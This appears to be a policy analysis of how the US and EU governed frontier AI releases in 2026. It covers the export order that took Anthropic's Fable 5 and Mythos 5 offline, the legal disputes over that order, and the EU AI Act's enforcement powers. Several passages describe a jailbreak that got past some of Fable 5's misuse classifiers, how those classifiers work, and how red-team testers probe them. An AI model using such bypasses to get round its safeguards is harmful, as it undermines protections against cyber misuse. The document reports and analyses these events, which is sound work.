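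Several observers doubted that developers could refuse in practice. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged afterwards. A legal commentary on Mondaq called participation potentially "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a company that declined might face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, told Yicai that a company could not refuse once the White House considered its model a national security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's.

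The administration can cite section 3(c), and Axios' source denied that the request to OpenAI meant a stricter approach in general. The source said the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and added, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." This reasoning supports treating similar models alike, but it also suggests that their developers should expect a request.

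The timing makes the pressure credible, because the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic less than two weeks before it approached OpenAI. OpenAI did not say that it feared the same treatment, and it had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But it had just seen officials take a competitor's models offline, so it could feel pressure without a written threat. Thierer's comparison with licensing goes too far in one respect, because a licence has published conditions and usually a right of appeal, and the new system had neither.

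### Later releases

According to Forlini, Google reported on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. This shows that the government had early access, but not that its tests changed or delayed the model.

The index is the best evidence that the system was in use after August. Officials were still clearing trusted partners on 17 September, so the government was taking part in decisions about access after the framework was complete. The index does not identify the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, within the period of the messages, but the dates alone do not establish that GPT-6 Astra was a covered model or that a review affected it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, after the last message in the index. The order does not require the government or the developer to announce a review, so the public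 cannot tell from a model's release whether officials tested it first.

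## An export-control order takes two models offline, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access to either model, and Anthropic switched both off for all users, including Americans. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

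President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the ban, and its section on frontier models rules out a mandatory licence. Commerce imposed the ban under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before American technology goes to foreigners. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the ban was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

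### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distil the model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offered it to the Glasswing organisations that already had Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted since April.

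Anthropic judged its safeguards strong enough for a general release less than three weeks after writing that no company's safeguards could prevent serious misuse of such a model. It had some evidence for this judgment, since outside testers, who were offered rewards, had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic wrote that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

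US officials had tested Fable 5 before its release too. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), though no law required that approval. If that account is right, the government reversed its decision within three days of the launch.

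### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic until further notice to get an individual licence before sending the models to any destination in the world or giving them to any "foreign person" wherever located. This included the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

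Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. By midnight the company had disabled both models worldwide.

The company's other models stayed available. Constantin reported that some early testers also kept access to Mythos Preview, including two American companies, the industrial security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

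### Why Americans lost access too

According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign persons.

An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but none of these proves nationality. They do not distinguish an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle from an American colleague, and they make an American on holiday in Rome look foreign. Even a passport check would not settle every case, because someone with an Indian passport may be a permanent resident of the United States.

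Business customers made the problem worse, because a company may open one account for thousands of employees, and software that uses the API may pass on questions from people Anthropic has never dealt with. Greenberg Traurig warned that the duty could extend to these customers too. If a foreign contractor used a coding tool that called Fable 5, the customer might have exported the model without knowing it. To keep serving Americans safely, Anthropic would have needed nationality information from all its business customers, and would have had to rely on it at the risk of criminal penalties.

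Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It might have built a verification system in a few months, but the order took effect immediately.

A ban by location would have done much less damage in the United States. Google and Meta had kept earlier products out of the EU while selling them elsewhere, and Anthropic could have similarly refused connections from abroad. But the ban would have missed foreigners living in the United States, and users abroad could have evaded it by disguising their location. Commerce later found a more workable rule by approving organisations rather than screening individuals.

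### A disputed jailbreak

In the letter, Lutnick justified the order by saying that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he did not give the facts behind this fear. Anthropic inferred from what officials told it that they were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, had found a way past some of the model's safeguards.

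David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, publicly defended the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), summarises his account. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that he associated with the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Neither of Anthropic's two public statements about the order mentions such a request.

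Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, described a demonstration that had found a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. In its account of 30 June, the company added a fact it had left out of the first statement, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

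If those comparisons are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep this particular result from them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration in an open letter to lift the order.

The comparisons are limited, however, because Anthropic ran them itself and had a commercial interest in the result. They also cover only what the Amazon researchers produced, and officials could reasonably worry about what a more determined attacker might get from a Mythos-class model by building on the same weakness. Anthropic replied that the technique had only bypassed its safety margin, meaning the blocks its classifiers place on probably harmless requests as a precaution, and had exposed none of the abilities that set the model apart.

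The government's own analysis is harder to assess because Commerce published no evaluation with its letters. In July, House members asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI, the department's testing centre, did such assessments.

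Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release a frontier model, because all current safeguards have such gaps. This is a good argument against applying the same rule to every model. In 2024 the British and American institutes routinely got round the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nobody recalled it. But the same gap matters more in a model that can build working exploits, so a government could sensibly demand more of Fable 5, though Lutnick did not specify in his letter how much more.

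Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks, which suggests that its concern about such models extended beyond Anthropic. That was only a request, however, whereas the order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties.

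### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed away to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "certain trusted partners" could have access to Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to the letter, or to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use the model too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

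The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Commerce did not explain how it had chosen them. Semafor also reported that US officials had worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A cabinet secretary, rather than Anthropic alone, now approved the list, but outsiders could see no more of the reasoning than before.

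Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the question is who might misuse the model, because members of the public might try to jailbreak Fable 5, while a power company that already has Mythos 5 has no need to.

Officials wanted their security concerns resolved before Commerce would release Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help, and says it blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of attempts. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests in ordinary programming work. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment of the old safeguards is striking because those were in place when Lutnick sent his first letter, but Anthropic is the only source for it.

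The company made promises as well as repairs. On 30 June it published four commitments:

- It would give officials early access to any model that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
- It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication.
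- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic presented part of this as a continuation of its existing work, but Lutnick's letter of the same day required commitments of this kind. Spencer Fane lists the three in the letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change". The letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

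Like other developers, Anthropic could still refuse early government access in principle, but it now risked losing the right to sell its models freely.

The company also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparisons are correct. Such a scale would have given both sides more definite criteria to argue about in June, although they could still have disagreed about the scores.

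The letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to restore Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The government therefore still had a say in who got the model, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve those partners.

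### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act is the permanent legal basis for the controls that BIS administers through the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls appear in a public list, but BIS can also tell one company privately, in a letter, that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.

Commerce had used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter suits cases where a shipment might leave before BIS can write a rule. Kessler told the House that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to approve these letters, and that no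 interagency review had taken place in this case.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both fit the order imperfectly.

The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user. But the section concerns users from particular countries. Its text, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela and refers to two further lists. Lutnick's order applied worldwide. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through a third country, and that this is what "diversion" means. Mayer Brown accepted that the public record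 gave the fear of diversion some factual basis, but found no precedent for a worldwide ban based on it.

The other provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, on emerging technologies, requires the president to set up a process in which several departments identify technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", as CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* shows. The process must include a public comment period. Commerce may then control the identified technologies, including through interim measures such as informing a person that a license is required.

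The order of those steps matters because Commerce's interim power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". If the departments never identified frontier models through the process, it is hard to see what the power applied to. Four members of the House, two from each party, raised this on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, what authority it had for skipping it. Kessler's later answer, that an "is informed" letter needs no interagency review, may be enough for section 744.22, but it does not address the wording of section 4817.

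Commerce also had no published control that named AI models. The Biden administration had created one in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of model weights and advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "stifled American innovation". In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed a broader control on two models by letter.

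Mayer Brown suggested a more open option. BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified, to publish the technical features that concern it. Every developer would then know which of its models needed a licence.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

If a lawyer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5 and a server in the United States sends back an answer, the order can lawfully cover her use only if Anthropic has exported something.

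The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as, among other things, sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second is called a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. For example, a chip maker in Texas that shows controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa has exported them to Brazil. The rule does not apply if the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States.

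A model's weights fit these definitions best. Rozenshtein considers them the actual technology, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to them is probably a release. Commerce therefore had a reasonable claim to control which of Anthropic's foreign employees could handle the weights, though Rozenshtein pointed out that this might shut out the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. But the lawyer in Toronto never receives the weights, so Commerce has to show that either her access to the model or the answer she gets is an export.

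#### The case that it exports nothing

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a release has to reveal the technology, and that a user sees none of the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said something similar in 2016, when it explained that a brief look at an item or merely potential access to technology does not necessarily count as a release.

The essay also compares models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States can be a deemed export, but showing object code cannot, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code. By the same logic, access to a model should not count as a release just because someone could extract the model's abilities from its answers. The comparison helps a foreign user in Seattle more than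 one in Toronto, because the exception for object code applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code abroad can still be an export. The better argument for the Toronto user is that no part of the model crosses the border.

BIS had long taken the same view of cloud software. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use as outside the controls so long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026 and that companies widely relied on them. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Together with the three opinions, the bill is good evidence that BIS did not already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm an existing one.

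#### The case that it exports technology

Commerce could point to distillation, which lets a rival acquire much of a model's ability without access to its weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this, so it cannot easily dismiss the risk as theoretical. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so it would justify a control on bulk use far more readily than a ban on the Toronto lawyer's one question. Fable 5 also already had classifiers to detect distillation.

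Rozenshtein offers Commerce a stronger argument, based on the model's answers. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and controlled items include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes a working exploit for someone abroad, the exploit itself may be technology, and Anthropic has clearly released it to the user. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a similar argument, that giving access to a capability resembles handing over controlled technical knowledge.

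This argument avoids the problem with "release" and matches what officials said they feared. But most of the models' answers have nothing to do with controlled items. To ban all access because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block them, so the legal question still depends on how serious the jailbreak was. Lutnick's letter was also poorly written for this argument, because it controlled the models rather than their outputs and did not identify the items that the outputs would help someone make or use.

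*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the practical case for the government, which is that if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, they should stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. That is sensible in an emergency, when waiting a week could be harmful. The argument supports a power to act quickly, but it doesn't show that Congress has granted one.

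Under the rules in force in June 2026, answering an ordinary question is probably not an export, but sending a working exploit abroad might be. The regulations exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls this a plausible defence for Fable 5. That defence is hard to reconcile with the argument that customers never receive the software, so Anthropic's case has a weakness too.

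#### A customer goes to court

Anthropic complied and did not announce a lawsuit, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable 5 into software for drafting and managing legal cases, filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June. It employs developers who work from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and it argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company also claimed a contractual right to the model. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so there was no longer a ban to overturn.

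### A power that worked despite the doubts

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Hosted models have one, the developer's servers, which is why Anthropic could shut off two models worldwide in an evening. The argument is much stronger for downloadable weights, which the government could not have recalled by letter.

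The weakness of the legal case also made little difference to Anthropic's choice that evening. The company could have ignored the letter and defended itself later, but its managers would have risked prosecution, and it had recently filed confidentially to go public. The government can stop a release with a power that a court might eventually reject, as long as the developer is unwilling to test that power in court.

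A member of the House asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to submit its model for review. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to all. Anthropic raised a similar objection on the night of the shutdown, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute and through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days earlier, with protection against political favouritism. He and Lutnick agreed that the government should sometimes be able to stop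 a release, but as of June 2026 Congress had not written rules for doing so.

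## Europe seeks access and gains enforcement powers, June to September 2026

On the night of 12 June, European users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an order from Washington. The EU had no part in that decision and no legal means of reversing it, because the AI Act does not require anyone to supply a model in Europe.

Euronews' *'Wake-up call'* (2026) reported European reactions the next day. The order revived a debate about Europe's dependence on American AI and the danger of an American "kill switch", according to *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) from BDM, a French news site for the digital industry. Apple and Meta blamed European rules when they kept products out of the EU in 2024, and the EU could have changed those rules. In June 2026 the obstacle was a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, which the EU could not have removed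 by changing its own laws.

Europe could try to build comparable models or negotiate for access to American ones. Jim Hagemann Snabe became the EU's Special Envoy for Industrial AI in June and by November was preparing a blueprint for an industrial AI strategy, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But his work concerned industry's adoption of AI, which could deepen Europe's dependence on American models as easily as reduce it. By September, negotiation had produced a result for only one EU agency.

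### ENISA waits for Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been negotiating with Anthropic since the spring. By June Anthropic had made it possible for the agency to use its restricted models, but the export order then blocked access. Even after Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, partners abroad had to wait for Mythos 5.

On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He said ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI dated the system card for GPT-6 Astra 3 September, so ENISA had the model no later than about a week after that date.

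News reports gave the EU's wait for access to Anthropic's model as either three months or five. The three months in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) run from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. BDM's headline refers to five months of negotiations, although its article dates the talks from June. Five months is about right if the count starts on 7 April, when Anthropic announced an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Both figures are defensible, but only the three-month figure measures how long ENISA waited for Mythos 5.

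The export order's licence requirement was in force for 18 of the 93 days between 9 June and 10 September, so it directly accounts for a small part of that wait. The US government's continuing say over foreign partners and the time needed to agree terms and meet Anthropic's security requirements may each explain some of the rest.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to verified organisations only, but BDM reported that ENISA had only the previous version, from June.

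BDM wrongly attributes the access to Article 55 of the AI Act, which lists the duties of companies whose models pose systemic risk and gives no regulator a right to access those models. The Commission can demand access under Article 92, but Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which describes a negotiated arrangement.

Even a successful demand under Article 92 would have let only officials or their experts evaluate the model, and banks and ministries still could not have used it to find flaws in their own systems. The Bundesbank's president had asked for all relevant institutions to have access. ENISA can pass on warnings and advice from its tests, but its access did not extend to any European bank.

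### How a case proceeds under the AI Act

The European Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties. It calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and its AI Office had been holding them since August 2025. If these talks are not enough, the Commission may use its formal powers, which form a sequence, though the law lets it skip some steps.

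#### Asking for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider has to keep, or any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. It doesn't have to suspect an infringement. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. According to RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request.

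The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly, though it is likely to ask twice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that a silent company risks a penalty at the second request.

#### Examining the model

The AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The first is to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so a request for information is the natural first step. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, and this does not require a prior request for documents. In both cases, the Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but does not need its consent.

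The Commission may then request access to the model. Its request must give the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the source code, the weights and the hosting infrastructure, as well as the means to inspect and alter the system's state while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider turn off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators do.

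This is much more than American and British testers are entitled to, since they get only what a developer agrees to give them. Anthropic sells Fable 5 in Europe, and because it is the same trained model as Mythos 5, an evaluation under this power could plausibly extend to the version without the cybersecurity safeguards, even if no European customer had it.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider their ties to the provider, including any contracts in the previous 12 months, and the provider may object that an expert lacks independence or competence. These safeguards could shrink an already small pool of qualified experts, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned how by working for developers.

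#### Requiring changes or withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, where these are necessary and appropriate. The word is misleadingly polite, since refusing is grounds for a fine. The Commission may ask for:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
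- a restriction on supplying the model in the EU, its withdrawal from the market, or its recall from those who already have it.

Only the second of these, a demand for better safeguards against systemic risk, requires a prior evaluation. As written, the article would let the Commission seek a model's withdrawal without having tested it. A court would probably not read the article so literally, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a withdrawal without evidence would be hard to defend. But the wording lets the Commission act quickly if the evidence comes from elsewhere, such as a provider's own incident report.

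A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic's promises to the US Commerce Department in June worked in a broadly similar way, but Commerce remained free to reimpose its order.

Providers also have more procedural protection in Europe than in the United States. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives them the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under that article, an authority must tell a company the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, give it at least ten working days to respond before deciding. Commerce gave Anthropic no hearing and about 90 minutes to comply with its order.

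#### Urgent cases

The Commission's procedural regulation also allows it to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To order them, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests one at first sight.

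The power to order interim measures is the closest the EU comes to being able to stop a release in advance, but it has two weaknesses. First, it requires an infringement, and most of a provider's duties begin only when it places the model on the market, so a company that has not yet released its model may not have infringed anything. Second, the power is set out in an implementing regulation that the Commission adopted under provisions about how to run evaluations and fining proceedings. A provider could argue that such a regulation cannot create a new power to ban a model. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only governs how it does so in an emergency. That answer is stronger for a model already on the market than for one not yet released.

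#### Fines

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its total worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

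The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks one of the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure under Article 93. A provider can therefore be fined for refusing to cooperate even if its model turns out to be safe.

Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus evidence, and may ask to see the Commission's file. Under *Article 101*, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, excluding time when the matter is before the Court.

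### A provider with no office in Europe

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. When the Commission requests access to a foreign provider's model, it can send the request to the provider's authorised representative in the EU. A foreign provider that never appointed one has already infringed the Act.

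Such a company is harder to compel. The Commission relies on member states to help collect fines, and they can collect from the company's property in Europe and perhaps from money that European customers owe it. A company with neither could leave the fine unpaid. A company could also leave the European market. A withdrawal order would then have little effect, but the company would remain liable for earlier infringements until the limitation period ended.

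The Commission therefore has considerable leverage over developers with large European businesses, but little over a developer that gives away its model weights and has no customers in Europe.

The US government could also obstruct a European evaluation. As worded, the order of 12 June would have barred Anthropic from giving the Commission access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. If Commerce issued such an order again, the Commission could require a provider to give access to a model while Commerce prohibited it under threat of criminal penalties. The provider would probably obey the American order. It could then argue in Europe that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent, or avoid the conflict by withdrawing the model from the EU.

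### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The Office now expected a provider to have worked out whether its model posed systemic risk, written its documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

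Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Euractiv that the safety questions were mainly about how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. They also covered the protection of physical infrastructure, the access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

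More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some reports mistakenly gave this figure as the number of developers that had to account for their safety practices. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions, but she confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission left others out because it had already been in close contact with them for months.

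The questions about outside evaluators and theft matter most for the release decision because they concern work that a developer should do before launch. A company that expects to answer them in writing has a reason to do that work properly. But the Commission was asking about models already on sale, and no launch depended on the answers. Separate questions about incidents involving AI agents followed in the autumn.

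### The AI Office's staff

Few people were available to read the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in late July that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Two days later Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted a Commission official who counted 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole Office. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures for the safety unit are close enough that they could describe the same unit on slightly different dates or with contractors counted differently. The 36 in Stan's headline excludes the lawyers and officials who work on compliance.

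If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, as those who led the Code's drafting had assumed, 38 safety staff works out to between two and eight people per provider. A team of that size could read a risk assessment critically, but would find it much harder to run its own tests on every major release at the current pace of releases.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all went to the two enforcement teams, their combined staff would rise from 72 to 110. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Hiring may limit the Office more than its budget does. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff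 at leading developers could easily earn more than $1 million. The Office can draw on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and by August it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would set the tone for years. That is good advice for a small regulator, but following it means targeting American companies, which has political consequences. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and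 threatened to retaliate.

By early autumn an ally of the Commission's president was criticizing the Commission for moving too slowly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November a group of non-profits and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check those declarations.

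### Why Britain had access sooner

The British government's AI Security Institute has none of the Commission's powers and tests models only with developers' agreement, but it had access to Anthropic's models well before ENISA did. It published tests of Mythos Preview in the spring, while ENISA was still negotiating. It had also tried to break Fable 5's safeguards by the time the model went on sale on 9 June. British testers had therefore worked with the model behind Mythos 5 at least three months before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access.

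The most likely explanation is the institute's record. Its testers had been examining unreleased models since 2024. They had their own hacking tests and a far larger budget than their American counterparts, so a developer that gave them a model could expect useful findings before launch. ENISA mainly advises on digital security and had less to offer developers.

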